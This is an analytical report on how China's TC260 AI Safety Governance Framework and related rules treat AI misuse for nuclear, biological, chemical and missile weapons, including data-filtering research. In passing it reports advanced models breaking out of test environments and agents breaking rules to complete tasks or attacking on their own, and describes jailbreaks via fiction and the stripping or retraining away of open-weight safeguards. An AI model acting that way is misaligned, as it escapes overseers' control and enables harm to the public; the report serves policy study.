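# Chinese AI safety frameworks and standards on the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction

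## The documents, the bodies that issue them and the terms they use

China governs artificial intelligence through laws, ministry rules, technical standards, guidance papers and company pledges, but it has no general AI law. Since 2024, several of these documents have covered how AI could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. The best known is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee, TC260, first published in September 2024 and has revised every September since. The documents that deal most directly with weapons are guidance and pledges, which carry no penalties of their own.

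Western writers usually group weapons of mass destruction as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). The framework groups them as nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons (核生化导), which adds missiles and does not name radiological weapons.

### Why AI bears on weapons

Building a weapon of mass destruction requires expert knowledge. Much of the science is public but scattered across papers, textbooks and patents written for specialists. Developers train language models on a large share of this material, and a model can assemble it and explain it at whatever level the user asks for. Many systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up documents and draws on them in its answer. Dangerous material that a developer kept out of the training data may therefore still reach the user through retrieval. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views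 AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point out that TC260 named this route in the framework's second edition.

Written knowledge is not enough to make a weapon, because laboratory work fails for small reasons that published methods leave out, and a beginner without a supervisor may never find the cause. An AI model can do some of the supervisor's work if it can suggest what went wrong from a description of a failed step. It can also put the stages of a long project in order and, when it runs as an agent with software tools, carry some of them out. It cannot supply materials, equipment or practical skill, and researchers disagree about how much uplift it provides. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from an AI system over what they could do with other available tools. An answer that a search engine would have given in a minute provides almost no uplift. Some senior Chinese scientists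 think the danger is growing. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University argued in a December 2025 lecture that the threat of CBRN misuse had risen from "low" to "medium", according to *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation.

Red-teaming, a common way to probe a model, means trying to make it produce harmful output, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as fiction. Chinese institutes also run safety tests, and Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that some of these tests check whether a model could advise a user on creating dangerous chemicals, though they could not always judge the quality of the work.

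A frontier safety policy is a developer's published plan for testing its most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presents the third version of Google DeepMind's policy. Such policies usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards or hold back a model.

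These plans work best when the developer keeps control of the model. Many leading Chinese developers instead release open weights, meaning they publish the model's trained parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. They cannot monitor copies on other people's machines or recall them. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) acknowledges that users may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open-source models, and that developers cannot repair every copy at once.

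### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both safety (freedom from accidents and unintended harm) and security (protection against attackers and threats to the state), and English translations of it vary. DataGuidance's *China* (2024), a short notice on the first edition of the framework, uses "safety" in its headline but "security" in its translation of the document's title. TC260's own English version uses "safety". *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes, sometimes uses "safety/security".

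The breadth of the word affects how to read a Chinese test result. According to the same survey, the safety component of Fangsheng, a state-run platform for evaluating AI models, includes gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". A company that reports passing a 安全 assessment may have tested its model for political content, for help with chemical weapons, or for both, and readers can tell which only from the list of test items.

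### Who answers to whom

Most of the domestic documents come from two branches of the state. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, data and public AI services, and reports to a Communist Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is part of the State Council, China's cabinet, and oversees the industries that build the technology.

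TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, writes standards for AI safety. Sources place it under different bodies. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* and the cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) place it under the national standards body, the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), while Sheehan and Singer place it under the CAC. These accounts are compatible if formal membership is separated from political direction. The committee belongs to the standards system, and it says in the preface to the 2026 edition that it works under the CAC's guidance. Older translations use its former name, the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee.

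The CAC also oversees CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre, which organised the drafting of the framework's second edition. *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the release notice from the state news agency Xinhua, lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's centre for data and technology support among the third edition's drafters. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements of the 2025 edition, so some of the firms that the guidance addresses also helped to write it.

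The main institution on the MIIT side is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the ministry that runs Fangsheng and has evaluated AI systems for outside clients since 2018. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that companies take part largely for commercial reasons, because a good score helps sell a product. CAICT also manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a group of companies and academic institutions that AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* treats simply as a part of CAICT. The AIIA issued the voluntary safety commitments of December 2024, and China Daily puts the number of participating companies at 17. CAICT therefore tests the products of companies whose trade body it runs, and neither CAICT nor the AIIA has the power to impose fines.

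Both branches take part in TC260. In March 2026 the committee set up a working group on AI safety led by Zhou Bowen, director of the government-backed Shanghai AI Lab. Concordia AI lists the group's vice-chairs as coming from CNCERT-CC, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre that evaluates the security of information technology. Both branches also take part in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that CAICT, Tsinghua University and others launched in February 2025 as the Chinese counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues conclude that CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad, and they saw few signs that it would test models domestically.

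### What binds whom

**Law.** The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws, and breaking one can lead to fines, the closure of a service or prosecution. The Criminal Law punishes people who endanger public security by illegally making, trading, moving or storing toxic, radioactive or infectious substances, whatever tools they used. No law yet specifically requires AI developers to prevent their systems from being misused for these crimes. In October 2025 the Standing Committee added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, in a chapter on state support and promotion. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* concludes that the article creates no new binding obligations for developers. Two groups of legal scholars have drafted general AI laws, but in spring 2026 Concordia AI still thought it unclear whether or when the state would adopt one.

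**Departmental measure.** Ministries and bodies of similar standing, including the CAC, issue these rules within the limits of existing law. The central example is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, issued by the CAC and six other bodies in July 2023. These measures are the basis for the filing procedure, in which a public AI service is assessed and registered before launch. Regulators punish breaches under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and similar statutes. Where those statutes set no penalty, regulators can warn or publicly criticise the provider and order it to correct the breach. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

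**Mandatory national standards** carry the prefix GB. Under the Standardization Law, companies may not make, sell, import or provide goods and services that fail to meet them. A mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, together with a departmental measure on the same subject. Enforcement has been most visible in this area. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes tougher enforcement in 2026 to the labelling requirements and to new rules for particular sectors. Labelling identifies text as AI-generated but does not prevent a model from producing dangerous text.

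A **recommended national standard** has the prefix GB/T, and companies may lawfully ignore it. It gains force when a contract or a binding rule refers to it, or when officials use it to judge an application. Officials use GB/T 45654-2025, on the basic security of generative AI services, in this last way. A provider that disregards it commits no offence but may fail to get its service through filing, which for a public chatbot can matter more than a fine.

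**Technical documents** are publications that TC260 can issue on its own authority, without the approval process required for a national standard. There is no penalty for not following them, but officials can still rely on them in practice. The committee's 2024 technical document on generative AI services was the forerunner of the national standard GB/T 45654-2025.

**Guidance framework.** The AI Safety Governance Framework is formally also a technical document, which is how the CAC described the second edition in an announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. It deserves a separate category because it consists of principles, lists of risks and recommended measures, with few requirements that an assessor could mark as passed or failed. Departing from it has no direct legal consequence but may have an indirect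 one. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, argued in an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can measure companies against the framework even though it is not mandatory.

**Industry pledge.** A company that breaks a pledge risks its reputation and perhaps its standing with officials. So far there is little reason to think these risks are enough to make companies keep their pledges. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories to the Seoul commitments, a set of international safety promises from 2024, had fulfilled them.

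A non-binding document can serve as the first draft of a binding one, and Sheehan and Singer expect this to happen much faster in China than in the United States. In January 2025, four months after the first edition of the framework, TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and some of the labelling standards were in force by that autumn. But TC260 had not yet updated the plan to match the framework's second edition when Concordia AI wrote about the new working group in spring 2026.

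### The main documents, October 2023 to late 2026

This ranking excludes diplomatic statements and white papers because they set out the government's position and place no duties on companies. They still shape the domestic texts. For example, CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) records that TC260 presented the first edition of the framework as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in October 2023. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference covers the action plan that followed the initiative, and its *AI Safety in China #24* covers the arms control white paper. The export controls of October 2026 are still a proposal. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* stated in a headline that month that the controls do not mean the end of open-weight releases.

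| Date | Document | Issuer | Legal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Chinese government | Diplomatic statement |
| February 2024 | Basic security requirements for generative AI services (TC260-003) | TC260 | Technical document |
| 9 September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | TC260 | Guidance framework |
| December 2024 | Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments | AIIA | Industry pledge |
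| January 2025 | AI Safety Standards System 1.0 (draft) | TC260 | Planning document, not binding |
| April 2025 | GB/T 45654-2025, basic security requirements for generative AI services | National standards authorities, from a TC260 draft | Recommended national standard |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Diplomatic statement |
| July 2025 | Restated and slightly expanded safety commitments | Companies, under CnAISDA | Industry pledge |
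| 1 September 2025 (in force) | Measures for labelling AI-generated content | CAC, MIIT and two other bodies | Departmental measure |
| 1 September 2025 (in force) | GB 45438-2025, labelling method | National standards authorities | Mandatory national standard |
| 15 September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | TC260 and CNCERT-CC | Guidance framework |
| 22 September 2025 | Guide to emergency response for AI | TC260 | Technical document |
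| October 2025 | Amendment to the Cybersecurity Law (in force January 2026) | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | Law |
| November 2025 | White paper on arms control | State Council Information Office | Policy statement |
| February 2026 | Safety commitments on AI agents | AIIA, with 13 companies | Industry pledge |
| 14 September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260 | Guidance framework |
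| October 2026 | Export controls on AI technologies (proposed) | Ministry of Commerce | Draft departmental measure |

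## How the TC260 framework describes the weapons risk

TC260 has changed its account of how AI could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. In 2024 the committee wrote that AI makes the work easier for people without expertise. A year later it wrote that AI models contain knowledge about weapons and that terrorists might gain access to it. Developers will test and protect a model differently depending on which of these risks worries them. Much of the new material in the framework's 2026 edition concerns AI agents and cyberattacks.

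### 2024: less skill needed

In the first edition, TC260 sorted the risks into two families, with 26 lettered items in all. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, such as biased data or unreliable output. Application risks come from the way people use the technology, and TC260 divided them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. Item 3.2.2(c), the last of the three real-world risks, covers weapons under the title "Risks of misuse of dual-use items and technologies".

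A dual-use item has both civilian and military uses. The Chinese term (两用物项) comes from export control, where it covers items such as certain chemicals and machine tools. The entry's title could mean either that AI is itself the dual-use item or that it is a means of misusing other ones. TC260 probably meant AI itself, since the entry goes on to discuss the improper use or abuse of AI, and elsewhere in the edition TC260 tells developers to follow export control rules when they provide models abroad.

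The official English version describes the risk of AI "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" who want to design, synthesize, acquire or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The word "synthesize" fits nerve agents and viruses but not missiles. The list omits manufacturing, which appears later in the same edition, in a measure on tracing what AI systems are used for. That measure is also where the committee uses the general term "weapons of mass destruction".

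The only people the item mentions are "non-experts". The term covers anyone without expertise, whatever their intent, from a curious student to a would-be murderer. TC260 mentioned terrorists in the preceding item, 3.2.2(b), together with violence, gambling and drugs. It warned there that AI could teach criminal techniques, but did not connect this to weapons of mass destruction.

The committee described the result as "serious risks" to national security, economic security and public health security. It gave no casualty figures and did not rank this harm above the others in the list. Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons shared one of the 2024 framework's 26 items with cyber weapons, meaning tools that automatically find and exploit software vulnerabilities and attack a wide range of targets.

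### 2025: knowledge out of control

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the second edition kept the overall structure of the first and added detail in every part. The description of the weapons risk changed a great deal. Sheehan and Singer quote the new wording from the English version: "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons".

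TC260's reasoning now starts with the training data. A model that learns organic chemistry also learns some things relevant to nerve agents, whether or not anyone intended it, and retrieval can add more. The committee warned that if nobody controls the combined result, "extremist groups and terrorists may be able to acquire relevant knowledge". Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge.

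The 2025 wording covers the same four weapons as the 2024 wording, but it defines the people of concern by their aims instead of their lack of skill. This matters for groups with both bad aims and good training, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its members included qualified chemists, who would not count as non-experts under the 2024 wording but clearly belonged to an extremist group. A careless hobbyist fits only the 2024 description.

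The phrase "loss of control" has two meanings in the framework, which can mislead readers of the English text. In the weapons passage, it means that states and companies can no longer control who has certain information, an old worry in non-proliferation. More often, it means that humans can no longer control an AI system. The contents page of the 2026 edition uses it in this second sense, as the translation of 失控. A count of TC260's mentions of "loss of control" would therefore combine the risk of terrorists obtaining weapons information with the risk of humans losing control of AI.

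Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an explainer cited by Sheehan and Singer that one of the second edition's most important changes was to bring existential risks into policy. His two examples were the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Lab made a similar point in a commentary on the CAC's website, which China Daily summarised. He argued that the core objective had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, and that the framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival, among other things.

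Hong's claim needs some qualification, because both of his examples were already in the 2024 edition, where TC260 listed AI seizing control from humans as an ethical risk in item 3.2.4(c). The 2025 edition explained both at greater length and put human control at the top of a new appendix on trustworthy AI. Hong went further than the 2024 wording by calling the weapons risk existential. Sheehan and Singer caution that such explainers are an imperfect guide to how officials will use the document, but a useful guide to how influential scholars read it.

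### What each account leaves out

The 2024 wording treats the risk as a lower skill barrier, which makes uplift, the extra help a model gives beginners, the thing to measure. The natural test is to give one group of beginners a model and another group only the internet, set both the same harmless stand-in task, and compare how far each group gets.

The 2025 wording is closer to describing a problem of controlling knowledge, meaning what information the model contains or can look up and who can extract it. A tester would ask the model dangerous questions and record how many it answers correctly or how many it refuses.

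The knowledge test and the uplift test can give opposite results for the same model. A model that recites a passage about a toxic chemical fails the knowledge test, but it gives the user almost no uplift if the passage is also in any university library. Another model might refuse every question about weapons but help a beginner work out why an ordinary-looking laboratory procedure keeps failing. It passes the knowledge test because it never states a forbidden fact, but its troubleshooting may still provide substantial uplift. A developer who tested only for knowledge would miss this second model, which is the more dangerous of the two.

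Each account also covers only part of the path to a weapon. The 2024 list of verbs is fairly broad, running from design to use, but it does not mention producing a substance in quantity, keeping it stable or hiding the work from the police. A project can fail at any of these points. The list also does not cover experts. A model that saves a trained microbiologist six months has helped her, but it has not removed a skill barrier, because she already had the skills.

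An account of the risk based only on controlling knowledge ends once the user has the information. It leaves out materials, equipment, money and hands-on skill, whose importance varies by weapon. The basic physics of a nuclear bomb has been public for decades, and the main obstacle is still getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which no chatbot can provide. For some biological agents, materials are easier to find and practical skill is the larger obstacle. TC260 groups all four weapons together, which makes it hard to tell where it thinks AI makes the most difference. The 2025 wording mentions "capabilities" as well as knowledge, so TC260 evidently did not think that information was the whole problem.

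The two accounts overlap. The 2024 edition described the risk in terms of skill, but it already asked developers to keep sensitive data on these weapons out of training, which is a way of controlling knowledge. The 2025 edition repeated that measure and explained it by describing the risk in terms of knowledge. This explanation also made the measure look weaker, because a developer cannot easily exclude knowledge that comes with ordinary science.

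Neither edition gives a baseline for "greatly reducing", which could mean that a project takes a month less or that someone with only a school education can do a doctoral student's work. Both descriptions also concern individuals and groups rather than governments, which have their own experts.

### 2026: agents, cyberattacks and catastrophic risk

TC260 released the third edition on 14 September 2026 at the opening of the national Cybersecurity Week in Jinan (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). Xinhua reported that the new edition follows the same order as the earlier ones, first classifying risks, then covering technical responses and wider governance measures.

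In the preface, TC260 says it revised the framework because AI models have moved from answering questions to performing tasks. It warns that, as a result, cyberattacks are becoming more automated and larger in scale, and risks once confined to computer networks are spreading to the physical world. Models have also begun to improve themselves, with results that humans may not be able to predict or control. The preface does not list weapons of mass destruction among these dangers. Since a preface presents what is new, we can infer only that TC260 did not consider the weapons risk the year's main development.

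Application risks now begin with AI agents, which have a heading of their own. TC260 lists four ways in which they can go wrong:

- An agent may misuse its identity or permissions, for instance after someone steals its credentials.
- It may misunderstand its task or have its goal hijacked.
- The tools it calls may be poisoned.
- Its memory may be corrupted or stolen.

The framework next covers robots and other AI systems with bodies. An appendix on managing agent risks takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, three times as many as the appendix on grading risks. In his interview with the state broadcaster CCTV, Wen Yuheng called agents the main difference from the earlier editions. He dated the change to late 2025 and argued that an agent's online actions can now affect the physical world.

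The committee had prepared this part in advance. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page TC260 report on agent security that identified 11 threats and matched each with countermeasures. The report grouped the threats by four agent capabilities: perception, planning, memory and action. The last three also appear in the framework's list. Both the report and the list deal mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and the unauthorised use of tools.

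In 2024, the framework listed cyber weapons in the same item as nuclear and biological ones, but in 2026 it covers AI's effect on cybersecurity under a separate heading, 2.2.3. The argument there resembles the earlier one about skill. TC260 writes that AI greatly lowers the technical threshold (技术门槛) for cyberattacks, because attackers can give instructions in everyday language, and that attackers could even build and spread autonomous cyber weapons.

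One of the cyber risks is that an agent with a legitimate task may break the rules to complete it, form an intention to attack and carry out the attack by itself. TC260 reports that in research and testing, advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks and broken out of test environments. Both earlier accounts of the weapons risk assumed that a person wanted the weapon, so neither covered this case. For now, this matters most in computing, where an agent can carry out an entire attack through software. To make a chemical or biological weapon, an agent would still need a laboratory and people or robots to work in it.

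The 2026 edition comes closest to a general statement on extreme risks in the opening paragraph of its principles, where TC260 calls for active study of consensus guidelines for dealing with catastrophic AI risks (积极研究应对人工智能灾难性风险的共识性准则). The list of principles in the 2024 edition had nothing similar. This is a modest commitment to study guidelines that do not yet exist, with no deadline and no body in charge. The paragraph does not define "catastrophic" or give an example, so it is unclear whether a chemical attack that killed hundreds of people would count. TC260 also calls promoting AI innovation the first priority in the same paragraph.

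The first numbered principle has a smaller change in the same direction. In 2024, TC260 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The 2026 version adds risks to human survival and development (人类生存发展). The fifth principle, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, explicitly mentions AI agents. It calls for defences against abuse and malicious use, and for AI to remain under human control at all times.

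Neither Xinhua's notice nor a longer CCTV report describes what the third edition says about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, so they do not show whether TC260 kept, moved or rewrote the 2025 passage. The subject was still under discussion four days before the release, when Concordia AI ran a brief whose headline reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from combining AI and biology.

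### Foreign audience or domestic plan

Some readers may suspect that TC260 writes about terrorists and catastrophe mainly for foreigners. These passages make China look like a responsible partner, and they place little burden on Chinese companies as long as the framework is not binding. If so, readers can learn something about Chinese diplomacy from the weapons passages, but very little about what regulators will require of Chinese developers.

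Some evidence supports this reading. TC260 said it wrote the first edition to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and to build consensus among governments, international organisations, companies and research institutes. It published an official English translation with each edition. In the second edition it also called for countries to share information on AI threats, and in the 2026 edition it asked for international consensus on governance. Beijing was calling for a UN-led framework at about the time the 2026 edition was released, according to Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework Amid Rising Concerns* (2026).

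Sheehan and Singer concluded that the second edition's main audience was domestic, partly because of when it was released. TC260 published it during Cybersecurity Week, an event for the Chinese public, although the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week. At the UN, China instead presented an initiative on international cooperation in using AI. Similarly, two weeks after the first edition came out a year earlier, Foreign Minister Wang Yi went to the UN Summit of the Future and announced a project to build AI capacity in other countries, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Both meetings would have been natural occasions to promote the framework if it had been written mainly for diplomats.

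Their other main argument is based on what followed the framework's release. The first edition soon led to the standards plan and the labelling standards described earlier. Ten days after releasing the second edition, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on classifying and grading AI risks. The framework also asks sector regulators to adapt its grading system to their own fields, an instruction that is of no use to foreign readers. Concordia AI adds that the mandate of TC260's new AI safety working group includes proposing a structured system of safety standards, and that members discussed this at their first meeting.

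Other evidence supports the domestic reading. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classifies TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) as applying mainly to the private sector. In CCTV's report on the third edition, the experts spoke mostly about work to be done inside China. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft that edition, described an assessment system in which companies test themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Tang Ning, of a cybersecurity industry alliance, said trade bodies could bring users and security firms together to write association standards, and even industry and national ones.

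Geopolitechs suggests that rivalry among Chinese institutions is another motive for the yearly updates, because they let the CAC keep its influence over AI policy by drawing on TC260's technical expertise. The same analysis predicted that the CAC would concentrate on domestic rules and leave international work to a new world AI organisation that China was promoting. The 2026 edition fits this prediction reasonably well, since its principle on international cooperation names the World AI Cooperation Organization (世界人工智能合作组织) as a platform for it.

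TC260 lists nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, the same fields in which China has long had export controls against proliferation. The list is another small clue that the passage came from Chinese security policy, or at least that someone put it into that vocabulary. A drafter who wanted to impress foreign AI safety researchers would probably have used their category, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

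The domestic reading is the stronger one for the framework as a whole, but it is less well supported for the weapons passages. The standards that Sheehan and Singer cite as results of the framework deal with labelling and grading, neither of which is specific to weapons. Even if most of the framework is a real plan, the weapons passages may be ones that nobody intends to turn into rules soon. The best evidence against that would be a standard that required assessors to test models for help with biological or chemical weapons and set a pass mark.

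### Weapons among some thirty risks

The TC260 framework does not rank its risks by importance. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty in the second edition and call their ranking a key question. They point out that the aim of controlling politically sensitive content has mainly driven China's binding AI rules so far, while concerns about privacy, discrimination and jobs have played a smaller part. They do not expect this to change, but they read the new attention to weapons and loss of control as an attempt to prepare for large-scale risks before they arise.

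The order of the 2024 list is consistent with this, although TC260 never said that the order was significant. The first application risk is "information and content safety", which includes threats to "ideological security", and weapons come eighth out of 13.

TC260's guide to emergency response for AI, issued one week after the second edition, is better evidence of how urgent the committee considers terrorist use of AI. The guide classifies incidents and explains how to handle them. Concordia AI found that one of its three types of incident is harmful and illegal content, with the sharing of hacking techniques as an example. The guide does not explicitly address frontier risks. If TC260 considered terrorist use of AI urgent, it might have been expected to include it. A more charitable explanation is that the guide relies on definitions of harmful content from existing standards, which take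 longer to change than a framework does. Concordia AI also thinks that the guide's reporting channels could later be used for more serious incidents.

Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's centre for data and technology support who helped present the third edition, told CCTV that two areas of compliance needed attention. The first was regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. The second was coordination on problems that span fields such as data security and personal information. Better guardrail tests would also help against weapons misuse, but he did not give that as the reason for them.

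Chinese institutions may also rank extreme risks low because they consider them unlikely in the near future. Concordia AI describes a report from a major state-affiliated think tank that accepted the danger of losing control over very advanced AI but gave it medium-to-low priority, on the grounds that it was improbable in the short term. That reasoning does not carry over directly to weapons, where a low near-term probability is harder to argue for because terrorists already exist and need only a somewhat better assistant.

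Opinion in Beijing seems to have been changing in 2026. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that AI safety, including misuse, had risen much higher on the government's agenda, and cited the second edition as one sign. The speaker thought the leadership had accepted that it needed to think safety through but had not yet made up its mind.

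## What the framework asks developers to do, and how it grades risk

In the first edition of the framework, TC260 named weapons of mass destruction in two countermeasures, one on choosing training data and one on tracing how people use AI systems. The framework lists the tracing measure next to one on limiting what a service can do. Its measures on monitoring and emergency response cover all AI incidents, including those involving these weapons.

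Western developers use similar safeguards. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, sorts current practice into five types: filtering of pre-training data, post-training techniques, monitoring, access control and evaluation before deployment. TC260's measures roughly match filtering, access control and monitoring. In 2024 the committee did not ask developers to train models to refuse requests about weapons, or to test before launch whether models would help with such requests.

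The 2024 edition of TC260's framework had separate guidelines for model developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public. SESEC reports that the second edition replaced these with guidelines for each stage of a system's life, and Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures in them. The 2026 edition also has four stages: developing the model, building and deploying an application, running it, and using it. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model enters at the second stage, after the model's developer has chosen the training data.

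### Excluding weapons data from training

The 2024 measure calls for strict selection of training data "to ensure exclusion of sensitive data in high-risk fields", and gives nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles as examples. TC260 did not say who should do this, but only the company that trains the model can, and it has to do so before training starts.

The main difficulty is the word "sensitive". Read narrowly, it covers weapon designs and production methods for nerve agents, which a developer could remove without much loss. But it could also cover anything that would help a weapons maker, including much of virology, toxicology and rocket engineering. A paper on how a virus enters human cells, for example, is useful both to a vaccine designer and to someone who wants a more infectious virus. If a developer removed all such papers, its model would be of little use in medicine.

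Taken literally, "ensure exclusion" is also a very high standard, because no filter catches every relevant passage in trillions of words. To check compliance, an assessor would need a definition of the material, an acceptable miss rate and access to samples of the training data. The measure provides none of these. An assessor could instead question the finished model, but a failure to answer would not by itself show that the exclusion had worked, because the developer may have trained the model to refuse.

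The second edition kept the measure. China Daily quotes its warning that terrorists could use AI to "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" these weapons. The 2024 risk description did not list manufacturing.

Several data risks in TC260's third edition bear on keeping weapons knowledge out of training data, although the committee did not write them about weapons. The edition lists a developer's failure to keep records of its training data as a risk, and without such records nobody could verify what the developer had left out. It also warns that knowledge and sensitive information remain hidden in a model's parameters and may leak if the model has not "forgotten" (遗忘) them. This suggests that a developer could also try to remove weapons knowledge after training. The edition further warns that synthetic data, meaning machine-generated training text, can allow someone to reconstruct sensitive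 originals. Similarly, a developer that filtered its own data carefully could reintroduce weapons knowledge by training on the output of an unfiltered model.

### What the evidence says about filtering

The most direct public test of this approach is *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed material related to biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. To filter the data, they first used a list of terms to find documents that might be relevant, then ran a slower, trained classifier on only those documents.

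The researchers tested the models on "proxy" knowledge, meaning facts related to biological weapons work that do not amount to instructions. The filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered ones, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtering also took little compute compared with the training.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models for up to 10,000 steps on as many as 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats, roughly the length of two thousand books. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training. The result matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. It is fairly easy to undo a safeguard that teaches a model to withhold what it knows, but an attacker with a filtered model has to find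 the missing material and train the model on it.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool would. They had not learned the facts, but they could read and reason about biology well enough to answer questions from a document. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that developers also need other defences.

Other work gives a mixed picture of how far the result extends:

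- Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), filtered for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. On a test of harmful knowledge, this removed about a third of the model's advantage over random guessing. That is a useful reduction but far from complete exclusion.
- Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, and this did less damage to the abilities they wanted to keep. Filtering also worked better as models grew. Their largest filtered models were about as weak in medicine as unfiltered models trained with 7,000 times less computation.
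- Black, Hanke and colleagues, in *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards* (2025), studied Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences whose developers had left out viruses that infect humans. Retraining it on sequences from 110 such viruses restored some of the missing predictive ability, including a weak ability to spot variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity.

Rathi and Radford's finding about scale is only partial evidence against the common worry that a larger model would work out the missing facts. Their models were much smaller than the ones people now use as agents. A model that can plan research for days may be able to use ordinary chemistry to work out what its developer removed, and none of these experiments tested that. The evidence is also mostly about biology and medicine. I know of no comparable public test for missiles or nuclear weapons, where a lack of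 knowledge is less of an obstacle anyway.

### Exclusion and the retrieval problem

TC260's own warning about retrieval limits what exclusion can achieve, and the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the gap is serious.

The measure is still compatible with the warning, because a user of a filtered model has to find the right documents or rely on a search tool to find them, and a beginner often does not know what to look for. Filtering also removes details that a model might otherwise add unprompted, such as a warning that a published method does not work as written. It helps most when the dangerous material is hard to find with a search engine.

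Exclusion needs a matching measure for retrieval, which would fall to a different company because the firm that deploys an application usually decides which sources it can search. A hospital that connects a model to its own library of treatment guidelines can check that library once and keep it clean. A chatbot that searches the open web has no fixed library to check, so its operator would have to screen the pages it fetches or the answers it gives. In its 2026 list of data risks, TC260 treats knowledge bases and web sources as places where attackers might plant false data, whereas the danger in weapons misuse comes from accurate documents.

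### Limiting services by user and use

The 2024 edition calls for limiting a service "according to users' actual application scenarios" and removing features that people might abuse. TC260 added that a system should not provide services beyond its preset scope. The service provider is mainly responsible for this work, setting the scope during design and enforcing it once the product is running.

It is fairly easy to see how a narrow product would comply with this rule. A bank's customer assistant, for example, should answer questions about accounts and decline questions about toxins. The provider could write down the intended scope, and an assessor could try a few hundred requests outside it. A general chatbot has no such boundary because its preset scope covers almost any question, so the rule gives the least guidance to the provider of the most widely used product.

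The instruction to cut features that "might be abused" is as vague as the word "sensitive". Someone could abuse translation, code generation or a summary of a chemistry paper. TC260 set no level of likelihood or harm at which a provider must remove a feature, so a provider could reasonably claim to comply after removing very little.

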